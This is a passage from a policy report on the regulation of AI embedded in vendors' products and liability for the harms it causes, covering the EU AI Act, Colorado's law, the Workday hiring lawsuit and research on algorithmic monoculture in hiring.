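| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The AI Act's high-risk rules for tools used in employment have been delayed from August 2026 to December 2027, according to National Law Review. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that the European Commission had wanted the high-risk rules to start once standards and guidance were available, but Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates, which customers can at least plan around. Article 50 was not delayed, and COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the Commission has issued guidelines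 on it.

Some products will be exempt from the high-risk duties even after those dates. If a vendor puts its ranking tool on sale before 2 December 2027, the duties apply only once the vendor significantly changes the tool's design. A vendor that rents a language model may soon lose this exemption, because it will have to replace the model when the provider retires it. It is unclear whether a new model alone counts as a significant change. It should if the model does the ranking, though a vendor might argue that only a component has changed. In June, CERRE reported that the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on modifications and on duties along the supply chain.

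A vendor with its own predictive model faces no such deadline and could sell the model unchanged to private employers for years without the new instructions. The exemption gives vendors a reason to keep old models, even though old models, such as Epic's first sepsis model, are not always the safe choice.

### US health software

The US government runs a certification programme for electronic health records. Certified software can qualify for incentives in federal programmes, so most vendors that sell to hospitals want the certificate. The Biden administration added a rule on predictive tools in 2023, and the rule took effect at the start of 2025. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that vendors must supply "source attributes" for the predictive tools they include in certified software. People in the industry call this information a model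 card, although a hospital gets it from the software vendor rather than from a company such as OpenAI.

The attributes include what the tool predicts, the uses its maker warns against, the data behind it, and how its maker tested it for accuracy and fairness. The rule also covers tests on outside data, though a vendor may answer that it has none. Even that answer helps a hospital decide whether to run a silent trial first. The rule's definition of a predictive tool includes some generative AI.

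ASTP/ONC, the agency in charge, has proposed removing these requirements. It published the proposal on 29 December 2025, less than a year after the rule took effect, and took comments until 27 February, according to its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025). The proposal would cut 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven more. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the model-card requirement would end on the day the agency publishes a final rule. The agency does not appear to have published one yet.

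Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* gives the agency's reasons as a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. Less than a year is a short time to demonstrate utility. The cards are probably most useful when hospitals choose new software, and many would not have done so in that period because hospital contracts often last several years.

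### Colorado

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 and replaced it before its main duties took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May, in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), that a lawsuit by x.AI could delay it.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers software that materially influences decisions about a person's job, education, housing, credit, insurance, health care or public benefits. Vendors of such software must tell customers its intended uses, known harmful uses, known limitations and, "to the extent known", the categories of data used in training. They must also provide instructions for monitoring and human review. A vendor that withholds information the customer needs for its own notices must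 say so. The EU could usefully copy that rule, since a customer that knows information is missing can ask about it, run its own tests or buy something else.

Colorado also requires vendors to tell customers within a reasonable time about any update likely to affect the software's output in a way that matters for its intended use. The bill counts changes to model parameters and default settings as updates, even if the product's name and interface stay the same. A vendor may use public release notes, as Salesforce does for model retirements, but only if it also notifies each customer directly.

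The law treats the two example products much as EU law does. It covers the ranking tool but not a tool used solely to summarise information for human review. The summariser would lose this exclusion if it started scoring each interview and managers relied on the scores. As in the EU, the terms of service can affect whether the law applies, since general chatbots are excluded if their terms prohibit use for important decisions and nobody markets or configures them for that purpose.

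Within 30 days of turning an applicant down, the customer must in turn describe to them the decision and the software's part in it. It must also explain how to request the software's name, version and developer, and the kinds of personal data it used. The customer has to provide these further details only as far as the vendor has supplied them.

Enforcement looks modest. Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. The legislature set aside $46,190 for 2026–27, assuming the work would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

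Most of Colorado's law doesn't apply to hospitals or to companies that serve them, except for employment decisions. If the federal government stops requiring model cards, Colorado's law won't replace that requirement for a product like Epic's sepsis model.

### Banks and their vendors

Bank regulators instead supervise the customer, which gives it a reason to press its vendor for information. In its guidance, the OCC (2011), which supervises national banks, told banks to require evidence from vendors of how they had developed their models. It said vendors should provide test results, state where their products might not work well, and keep clients informed about performance. It also told banks to check each model against their own outcomes and have a plan in case the vendor withdrew it.

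On 17 April 2026, the OCC and two other federal agencies replaced this guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges that a bank may not receive a vendor's code, data or methods. It describes "sound practice" as understanding the vendor's model, validating it and monitoring its results. It no longer says that vendors should provide test results, and its section on vendors doesn't mention a plan in case the model becomes unavailable. That omission is unfortunate because model providers now retire models every few months.

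The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of models makes a bank unsafe or breaks the law. Lighter requirements are reasonable for a small bank with a few simple models, which doesn't need the same controls as JPMorgan. But small banks have the least power over vendors. An official document that said vendors "should provide" test results helped them in negotiations, even if no examiner ever asked about it.

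The guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI. It applies to a traditional model that estimates whether a borrower will default, but not to an assistant that reads the borrower's file and drafts a recommendation for the loan officer. The agencies say they excluded such AI because it is new and changing quickly, and they leave banks to choose suitable controls. CRA (2026) reports that the agencies plan to ask for public comment on it.

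### Is mandatory disclosure worth the trouble?

The best argument for compulsory disclosure is that customers cannot meet their own duties without it. The association can't watch for a ranking tool's known failures if the vendor never describes them, and a Colorado employer can't give a rejected applicant a version number the vendor hasn't supplied. Large customers can bargain for this information, but small ones usually can't. BHM Healthcare Solutions' *HHS Proposes HTI-5 Rule to Deregulate Health IT* makes a similar point, that removing the model cards would shift accountability for safe use to health care organisations.

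Vendors object that disclosure can reveal trade secrets. This is a serious concern for code, weights and the exact wording of prompts, but the laws mostly don't require vendors to disclose those. Colorado expressly protects trade secrets, as does the EU in Article 53. An error rate is much harder to defend as a secret, since any customer with enough time and a contract that permits testing could measure it. The bigger danger may be that these exceptions are too generous, because a customer can rarely tell whether a vendor is protecting an invention or hiding a bad result.

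The work of compliance is a better objection, especially for small vendors. BHM Healthcare Solutions gives the government's estimate that the health proposal would save developers 1.4 million hours of compliance work. The estimate covers the whole package, so it doesn't show how much of that work comes from model cards. Suppose a vendor spends 200 hours a year keeping one document up to date, and each customer that reads it saves two hours of its own research. If the vendor has 5,000 customers, the document saves more time than it takes once more than 100 of them (2%) have read it. If the vendor has only 50, the document takes more time than it saves even if they all read it. This is a reason to ask less of small vendors, as the omnibus does to some extent by letting smaller companies supply simplified technical documentation.

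Critics also say that nobody reads these documents. There is little evidence on how often hospitals consulted the federal model cards. The agency found that the cards had no demonstrated utility, but that doesn't show they were useless. Still, many hospitals kept the first version of Epic's sepsis model long after the Michigan researchers had published its poor results, and another document would probably have made little difference to them.

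The most valuable readers of Epic's disclosures, which came before the federal rule, were a few specialists whose published work then helped everyone else. Patel and colleagues could compare Epic's figures with independent results only because Epic had written its figures down for customers. The Michigan researchers could explain much of the gap in the sepsis scores because they knew how Epic had defined sepsis. Counting how many nurses or administrators open a model card would miss this benefit, which would be larger if the cards were public.

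What a law requires vendors to disclose probably matters more than how long the disclosure is. Colorado requires vendors to disclose "known" limitations, so a vendor that never tests its product has little to report. GSA's clause has a similar weakness. Article 13 of the AI Act is better designed because it requires vendors to state their product's tested accuracy, which they can't do without running a test. Even then, the accuracy figure needs a definition beside it, as Epic's sepsis figures did.

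## Who is liable when an embedded model causes harm?

A vendor can disclose everything the law requires and still sell a tool that wrongly rejects people. The affected person may seek compensation, a regulator may seek penalties, and the customer and vendor must settle which of them pays. Separate rules govern each dispute, so a customer can owe money to a job applicant and still have a claim against its vendor. So far, responsibility has fallen mostly on customers, because they deal directly with the affected person. A US lawsuit against Workday, which sells personnel software, may extend that responsibility to vendors.

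### Customers that relied on a supplier

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition software from two outside vendors in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. When the software reported a match, staff might follow the shopper, order them to leave or call the police. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, alleged that thousands of the matches were false.

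According to the FTC, Rite Aid had not asked either vendor whether anyone had tested the software's accuracy, even though one vendor stated in its contract that it made no promises about accuracy. The FTC also alleged that Rite Aid did no accuracy tests of its own before launch, fed the system poor-quality images and had no procedure for tracking false matches. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted a settlement that banned it from using facial recognition for security for five years. The FTC did not name either vendor as a defendant.

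The usual disclaimer of accuracy protects a vendor from claims by its customer, but it does not protect the customer from a regulator. It may even count against a customer that signed it and then did not test the model.

Air Canada lost a much smaller case in February 2024. Its website chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia rejected this argument and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a page or a chatbot. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

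The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. The conversation took place in November 2022, so the chatbot may not have used a language model. But the tribunal's reasoning does not depend on the technology or on who built it. The case left open whether a supplier should repay the airline, and C$812 was too small a sum to justify pursuing the question. If the same answer had cost 10,000 travellers C$650 each, the total would have been C$6.5 million, and the airline's contract with its supplier would have mattered a great deal.

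### The vendor as the employer's agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. One of the jobs closely matched his existing contract work for Hewlett Packard. In 2023 he sued Workday for discrimination instead of suing the employers.

US laws against job discrimination apply mainly to employers, but they define "employer" to include an employer's agent. Workday argued that it only sells software. Judge Rita Lin ruled in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) that a vendor can be an agent if its customers hand over a task employers traditionally do, such as rejecting applicants. She found it plausible that Workday's customers had done this. The ruling did not establish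 that they had, because a court deciding a motion to dismiss assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true.

Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers that buy it do not know this. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know what the tool was doing to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor could not be liable either, nobody would be. The argument is strong because customers that cannot see how an embedded model works are ordinarily in the same position as these employers.

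The theory does not cover every vendor. As Law and the Workplace (2024) explains, a company that sells a spreadsheet is not an agent when an employer uses it to sort applicants in a discriminatory way, because the spreadsheet plays no part in the hiring decision. The vendor of a meeting summariser would normally not be an agent either. The vendor of a tool that rates applicants with its own model probably would be, even if a recruiter makes the final choice.

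Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The remaining case is mainly a claim of disparate impact, meaning that a practice harms one group more than others, regardless of intent. In March 2026 she confirmed that job applicants can bring such claims based on age. HR Dive (2026) notes that two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held the opposite, so this part of the case could fail on appeal.

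In June 2026 Lin also let claims under California law proceed. These included some by people who live and applied for jobs outside the state, because they allege that Workday designs and runs its screening tools from its California headquarters. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* reports that Workday said it should not be liable where its customer would not be. Lin disagreed and held that California law can make an agent directly liable for its own conduct. If that ruling stands, a vendor could have to compensate a job applicant even when the employer is not liable.

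### What the 1.1 billion figure counts

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which, unlike most class actions, includes only people who choose to join. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) limits the collective to people who were 40 or over and have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020. Workday's AI must also have scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application without recommending them, and either passed that result to the employer or rejected the application automatically.

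News coverage of the case often mentions 1.1 billion rejected applications. The number comes from a brief in which Workday argued that the collective would be too large to manage. Workday started from Mobley's figures for 2023, which were 266 million applications and 24 million job offers. That leaves 242 million applications without an offer, or about 1.09 billion over the roughly four and a half years at issue.

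The figure counts applications, so a person who applied for 100 jobs appears in it 100 times. It includes applicants under 40 and applications to employers that never switched on Workday's AI. It is also extrapolated from a single year, and Lin noted that the estimate ignored the limits on who could join. A Workday manager stated that customers received more than 1.1 billion applications between 2020 and 2024, but that number includes successful applications. Neither figure shows how many people Workday's AI rejected, or even how many it scored.

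### Workday's defence

Workday says its customers make all the hiring decisions. Its brief compares its recruiting software to Microsoft Word, an off-the-shelf product that each buyer uses as it likes. The feature at the centre of the case, Candidate Skills Match, compares an application with the job posting and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Employers can turn the feature off or ignore its labels.

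Workday also has a good explanation for some of the plaintiffs' most striking evidence. Mobley applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 one morning and was rejected less than an hour later, which suggests that no person read his application. But an employer can set the software to reject, for example, everyone who is unwilling to relocate. Ordinary software would then be applying the employer's own rule, and under Lin's reasoning Workday would not be liable for it. This does not explain the "low" labels, which Workday's model produces. Lin wrote that a person who received one could count as having been denied a recommendation.

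Workday told HR Dive that its tools are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability. This matters less now that the plaintiffs no longer have to prove intent. A model that isn't given dates of birth can still rate older people lower if it gives weight to something correlated with age, such as graduation year.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the filings, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the people who joined. It also points out that the three features now in dispute came from two companies and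 were trained on different data, which makes them harder to treat as a single policy.

Workday argues that the plaintiffs described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This argument is weaker than it looks, because most applications end that way at almost any employer. By Mobley's figures, only about 9% led to an offer in 2023. A useful comparison would show whether older applicants did worse than younger ones where the AI was on, and whether the gap was smaller where it was off.

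Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained does not include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. This is a serious problem for the plaintiffs, who must prove both a disparity and its cause. Such a claim is hard for outsiders to prove because the applicants do not know whether a model scored them, the employers may not have recorded their ages, and Workday's contracts generally bar it from looking at applicants' personal data without the customer's consent or a court order.

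Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members could still sue individually, but few people would pay for experts to examine a hiring model over one job they didn't get. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminates.

Private lawsuits matter more now because federal regulators have stepped back. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces job discrimination laws, supported Mobley earlier in the case. President Trump then ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Some states are tightening their rules instead. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that since October, a Connecticut law has barred employers from using AI as a defence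 to discrimination claims.

A lawsuit against Eightfold AI, described in HR Dive, relies on a different theory. It alleges that the company compiled reports on applicants without their knowledge and ranked the applicants by "likelihood of success". The plaintiffs want the court to treat these reports like credit reports, which people have a legal right to see and dispute. If the plaintiffs win, applicants could correct an error without first having to prove discrimination.

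### When the vendor overstates its accuracy

A regulator can also pursue a vendor for misleading its customers, even if nobody has been injured. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a generative AI product that summarised patients' conditions for doctors and nurses, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general investigated and concluded that the company's accuracy figures were probably wrong and may have deceived hospitals.

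Pieces denied wrongdoing and settled in September 2024. It paid no fine but agreed to warn customers about known harmful uses. It also agreed either to explain in its marketing how it defines and calculates such figures or to have an independent auditor support them. The case was the first such case in Texas against a maker of generative AI for health care.

Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence would require grading about 300,000 summaries and finding no severe errors. At ten minutes each, that would take 50,000 hours. A hospital that saw the advertisement could have learned a lot by asking how many summaries Pieces had checked and what it counted as severe.

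### Europe's new product liability rules

From 9 December 2026, the EU's new Product Liability Directive should make it easier for people injured by faulty software to claim compensation. The directive treats software as a product, whether the buyer installs it or uses it over the internet. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. The directive covers products that go on the market after that date, and rules from 1985 still apply to older products.

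Suppose a Dutch hospital's record software starts using a new model for its summaries, one summary leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy, and the hospital gives her the drug, causing lasting harm. She could claim against the vendor. She could also claim against the model provider, as the maker of a component, if a defect in the model made the software defective. The vendor could not avoid liability by arguing that the software was sound when the hospital bought it, because makers remain responsible for defects their own updates introduce.

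The patient cannot examine the model, and the directive makes some allowance for this. Once she shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the vendor refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the vendor can try to rebut this. A court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that her account is likely. A vendor that kept no record of which model wrote the summary would have difficulty rebutting these presumptions.

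Vendors may argue that a wrong summary is bad information, not a defective product. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021, under the old directive, that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. That argument looks weak for a summariser that gets the record wrong, because its only job is to report what the record contains. It may be stronger for a general assistant that gives poor advice.

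The hospital cannot use the directive to recover its own losses, because only individuals can claim. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but not property or data used only for professional purposes. It was written to protect people who never had a chance to negotiate, and it leaves businesses to rely on their contracts. That makes sense for a hospital group with lawyers, but less sense for a charity that accepted standard terms with a click and had little more chance to negotiate than the patient did.

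The directive also does not help someone who loses a job opportunity, because discrimination and purely financial loss are not grounds for a claim on their own. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that might have made some of those cases easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Claimants also have to sue under their own country's version of the product liability rules. If their country is late in passing one, they generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company.

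### Indemnities and insurance

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses from a particular kind of claim, usually including legal costs. Several AI companies offer business customers an indemnity against copyright claims. In 2023, for example, Microsoft promised to defend business customers sued for copyright infringement over Copilot's output and to pay any resulting damages, provided the customers had left its content filters on.

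Vendors' promises to cover copyright claims rarely extend to wrong answers. One reason is that the risk of a copyright claim depends largely on how the developer trained the model and what the filters catch, so it is similar for every customer, while the harm from a wrong answer depends on what the customer does with it. A mistake in a meeting summary might do no harm or lead to an unfair dismissal, and a vendor charging both customers the same price cannot easily insure them against it. This reason is less convincing for a product with a single purpose, such as ranking job applicants, because the vendor knows what a mistake will do.

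Some contracts require the customer to indemnify the vendor against claims that arise from the customer's use of the software. If a court holds a vendor liable to applicants as an employer's agent, the vendor may try to recover the money from the employer. Duane Morris advises employers to check what their contracts say about warranties, indemnities and audit rights. US employers have particular reason to do so, because the Supreme Court held in 1981 that an employer liable for pay discrimination has no general right under federal law to make another responsible party share the cost.

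Insurance may not cover the harm. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These policies mostly cover injuries and property damage, so a claim over hiring would usually fall under a separate policy for employment disputes. But W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, has written a much broader exclusion for any use of AI, which it can add to directors' and professional liability policies. Other insurers, including some at Lloyd's of London, now sell cover specifically for AI failures.

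Insurers have good reason to be cautious, since one faulty model could lead to claims from thousands of policyholders at once. The exclusions are especially difficult for customers of embedded models, who may not know what kind of model they are using. If a vendor replaces a predictive model with a generative one, a customer could lose part of its cover without changing anything itself.

### An unannounced model change

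Suppose an American retailer uses a tool that rates job applications, and its recruiters read only those rated "strong" or "good". Before March, 30% of applicants aged 40 or over and 32% of younger applicants receive one of those ratings. On 1 March the vendor switches to a new language model without telling anyone. The new model gives lower ratings to people with employment gaps or experience it classifies as outdated. Over the next three months the retailer receives 1,000 applications from people aged 40 or over, and only 20% of them are rated "strong" or "good", while the rate for younger applicants stays at 32%.

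| | What it could have known | What it might owe |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | How the new model did in general tests, but probably not how it rated this retailer's applicants | To the vendor, whatever their contract promises |
| Vendor | The date of the switch, and how both models rated the same test applications | To applicants, compensation if a court treats it as the retailer's agent |
| Retailer | That fewer older applicants were getting through | To applicants, compensation for discrimination |

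The retailer could have noticed the new model's effect without knowing about the model. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 20%, it would need about 290 older applicants from before the change and 290 from after it. At 1,000 applicants in three months, each group would take less than four weeks to collect. The retailer would also need a record of age, or a substitute such as graduation year, and someone to check the numbers. Rite Aid got into trouble for not keeping such a count.

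Ignorance is not a defense for either the vendor or the retailer, since disparate impact liability does not require knowledge. Under US age discrimination law, a defendant can win by proving that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. The retailer would struggle to prove this without the vendor's help, because it does not know what the model relied on, and the vendor might prefer to blame the retailer for ignoring everyone rated below "good".

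An applicant knows only that the application failed, and even a lawyer would find it hard to show which applicants lost out. The old model would have passed 300 of the 1,000 applications to a human reader instead of 200, so at least 100 people lost that chance. The vendor could identify many of them by running the old model on the same applications. If the provider has retired the old model by the time anyone sues, the vendor can do this only if it kept its own copy of the weights.

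*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman et al., 2025) distinguishes stopping a harm, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. Correction would be the best remedy here if someone spotted the problem early. The retailer could switch the tool off and have recruiters read the older applicants' rejected applications while the jobs were still open. Reading 800 applications at five minutes each would take about 67 hours. Other people would have the jobs by the time a court could order compensation.

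Suppose nobody notices in time, and ten of the 100 applicants would have been hired. If each lost $20,000 in pay, the retailer could owe $200,000 before legal costs. Its claim against the vendor depends on the contract. If the vendor promised notice of model changes, it breached the contract by giving none, but a liability cap of one year's fees, $60,000, would leave the retailer to pay the other $140,000. If the vendor reserved the right to change models at any time, the retailer might recover nothing. The contract does not bind the applicants, so they could still sue the vendor directly if the agency theory holds.

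That division of the cost seems wrong here. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes that the organisation using the AI should remain mainly responsible to its regulator, but that the law should also give suppliers a share based on what they contributed, knew and could have prevented. The vendor chose the date of the switch and had access to both models, so it could have compared them beforehand. It should bear most of the cost if it said nothing, but the retailer should bear most of it if the vendor provided a warning and test results that the retailer ignored.

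An applicant to the Irish housing association would rely on different laws. Irish equality law would let them claim against the association as the prospective employer, and EU data protection law gives people rights over decisions made entirely by automated means. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, made such a decision itself when it produced a score that a lender relied on heavily. The reasoning resembles Lin's, in that the company that produced the score could not simply shift responsibility to the customer that acted on it. But SCHUFA compiled its scores for its own business, while a hiring vendor usually processes applicants' data on the employer's instructions, so an Irish court might still hold the association responsible, not the vendor.

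## Are vendors becoming unaccountable chokepoints?

A vendor that switches models for one retailer has usually switched them for its other customers too. An older applicant who applied to ten of those employers could get ten low ratings for the same reason, and each employer would see only one of them. The charge that vendors have become unaccountable chokepoints combines three claims: many organisations depend on a few vendors or models, their failures therefore coincide, and nobody can make the vendor answer for them. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a widely used vendor may be easy to replace, and one that is hard to replace may still answer to a regulator.

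### How concentrated is the supply of AI?

Cen and colleagues started their map of about 9,700 organisations with 36 model providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. For each month since November 2022, they searched Google for pages about each provider's partnerships and deals. A language model then read more than 13,000 pages and recorded every link it found, such as one company supplying another with a model. The researchers checked 50 links by hand. They confirmed 45 in every detail, found an error in one and could not check the other four.

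They then measured how unevenly the links between companies are spread.

| Type of link | Companies | Share of links held by the top tenth | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,677 | 80% | 51 |
| AI models | 1,204 | 85% | 28 |
| Chips and computing | 740 | 86% | 18 |
| Data | 559 | 71% | 38 |

The last column comes from the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration. The index is the sum of the squares of each company's share, and dividing 1 by it gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same concentration. For example, four companies with a quarter each have an index of 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, and 1 / 0.25 = 4. Links that involve models are spread across 1,204 companies but are as concentrated as if 28 companies held equal shares. Concentration has risen since 2023, even as more companies joined the network.

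These figures measure publicity as well as dependence. A search for OpenAI's partnerships finds pages about OpenAI, so the 36 starting companies would look central even in an evenly balanced industry. Each link also counts the same whether it is worth billions or a few thousand dollars. Cen and colleagues think weighting companies by revenue would probably show more concentration, so the two errors may partly cancel out.

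The map leaves out private deals, so it doesn't change if a meeting tool switches model providers without a press release. Its coverage is also thinnest for the companies that matter most here. Zoom, Salesforce, Workday and Epic were not among the 36 starting points, so their links appear only where they come up on a page about a model provider. The map is good evidence that a few companies dominate the supply of models, but it shows much less about the vendors that sell those models inside other products.

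### Vendor, model provider or cloud host?

A company with many links is a chokepoint only if it is also hard to replace. Cen and colleagues did not measure how hard companies are to replace, but they did look for companies that connect otherwise separate clusters of the network. Google had the most links between clusters (574), followed by OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic. They also scored how far upstream each company is, meaning how much it supplies compared with how much it receives. For links that involve supplying models, Together AI and Amazon, which host other developers' models, scored higher than Anthropic. When the researchers included other kinds of supply, the chip manufacturer TSMC scored highest and Salesforce was near the bottom, among the buyers.

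The chokepoint differs from one party to another. For a hospital, it is the vendor, because the hospital's records, staff training and daily routines are tied to the vendor's software. The hospital may not care which company's model writes its summaries, as long as they are accurate.

The chokepoint for a vendor may be its model provider, but less often than one might expect. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Clash With Pentagon Puts Legal Tech Vendors on Edge*, the head of August, a start-up that sells software to law firms, says its product could run on different models without disrupting service. Another person quoted expected products that rely heavily on Claude to get worse if they had to switch. Both could be right, since a vendor that has tuned its instructions to one model has more to redo when it switches.

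A cloud host can be harder to avoid than a model provider, because a vendor may be able to change models without changing hosts. Salesforce could replace Claude with another model on Amazon's service and remain just as dependent on Amazon. A vendor's financial interest in a provider may also affect how readily it switches. Amazon and Salesforce's venture arm have both invested in Anthropic.

Microsoft comes closest to being a chokepoint at every level, because it sells the office software, runs the cloud and trains some of the models. A Copilot customer can turn off Anthropic's models in the settings but still depends on Microsoft.

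### Five employers, one mistake

Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants, and one good applicant applies to all five. If the employers make mistakes independently, the chance that all five reject this person is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. If all five rely on the same model and it scores the applicant the same way each time, the chance is 1 in 10.

Suppose good applicants each apply to five employers, and each employer's screening tool wrongly rejects 10% of them. They average half a wrong rejection each, whether the tools make independent mistakes or all use the same model. With independent mistakes, 41% of applicants get at least one wrong rejection (1 − 0.9^5), but nearly all of them pass at another employer. With a shared model, 10% are rejected by all five employers and the rest by none. An employer can't find this problem by testing its own tool, because the tool's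 error rate is 10% either way.

Most real cases probably fall between fully independent errors and identical ones. Suppose a vendor's models have trouble with a fifth of good applicants, and each employer independently rejects half of that group and no other good applicants. Each employer wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants, and the chance that all five employers reject the same good applicant is 0.2 × 0.5^5, or 1 in 160.

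*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) describes a man who learned that every firm he had applied to used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition. "Algorithmic monoculture" is the usual name for many decision-makers relying on the same or similar algorithms. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues studied whether models that share components tend to produce the same outcomes for the same people. Researchers have since used their measure of the harm, the share of applicants whom every employer screens out.

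Several of the same researchers later measured it in a real product. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics, a hiring software vendor, had scored for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played short online games designed to measure traits such as attention and appetite for risk. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to recognise people who played like a group of at least 50 of the client's current employees. It reused an applicant's results for up to 330 days, so one poor performance could count against them in later applications.

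Among people who applied for four positions, the models recommended rejecting 10% from all four. Among those who applied for ten, they recommended rejecting 4% from all ten. On average, the models recommended rejecting 41.8% of applications. If every position had rejected people independently at that rate, about 3% would have been rejected from all four (0.418^4) and 0.02% from all ten. This comparison is rough because people who apply for many jobs may choose more selective ones, but the researchers also used each position's actual rate and found that significantly more people were rejected from every position they applied for than chance would produce.

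The researchers found 42 models that more than one employer used, but very few people had applied to two employers with the same model, so few were rejected repeatedly by the same one. Most of the overlap in decisions came from separately trained models that scored the same game results in similar ways. A customer whose vendor promises a custom model may therefore still make many of the same decisions as the vendor's other customers.

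The study doesn't show how many of the rejections were mistakes, because the researchers didn't know who would have done the jobs well. Some people may have been poor candidates for everything they applied for, but that can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant passed at least 52.

Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an experiment in which other researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US employers. In that experiment, about as many applicants were rejected by every employer they applied to as would be expected if the employers had decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the extra rejections at pymetrics' clients may be distinctive to algorithms from a single source. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the experimenters designed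 the invented applicants to be about equally appealing, which gave employers little reason to agree on any of them. Real applicants vary in ability, so human recruiters working separately would also agree about some of them.

### A better algorithm can make hiring worse

A shared algorithm can also harm the employers that use it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same group of candidates. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. A firm can use its own recruiters' ranking or buy a more accurate one from a vendor, which sells the same list to both firms.

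In this illustration, three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. Each pair in the wrong order multiplies the probability of a ranking by 0.5 for a firm's recruiters and by 0.46 for the algorithm. The recruiters rank all three candidates correctly 38% of the time, and the algorithm does so 41% of the time. The table gives the average value of the people hired.

| | Firm that hires first | Firm that hires second | Total |
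|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own recruiters | 7.14 | 5.27 | 12.41 |
| Both use the algorithm | 7.36 | 5.00 | 12.36 |

The algorithm helps whichever firm hires first. The firm that hires second does worse, because it has to take the next name on the same list, which may rank the best candidate last. Its own recruiters would have assessed the candidates independently and might have spotted that person.

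When both firms use the algorithm, each averages 6.18. A firm that went back to recruiters while its rival kept the algorithm would average 6.14, so neither has a reason to switch. If both used recruiters, each would average 6.21, but either could raise its average to 6.38 by buying the algorithm. So both buy it and end up slightly worse off than if neither had.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen at any level of human accuracy, under two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, a ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. And the firm that hires second must do better when its rival used a less accurate ranking. They consider an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it gains nothing by choosing it over its own recruiters. At that point:

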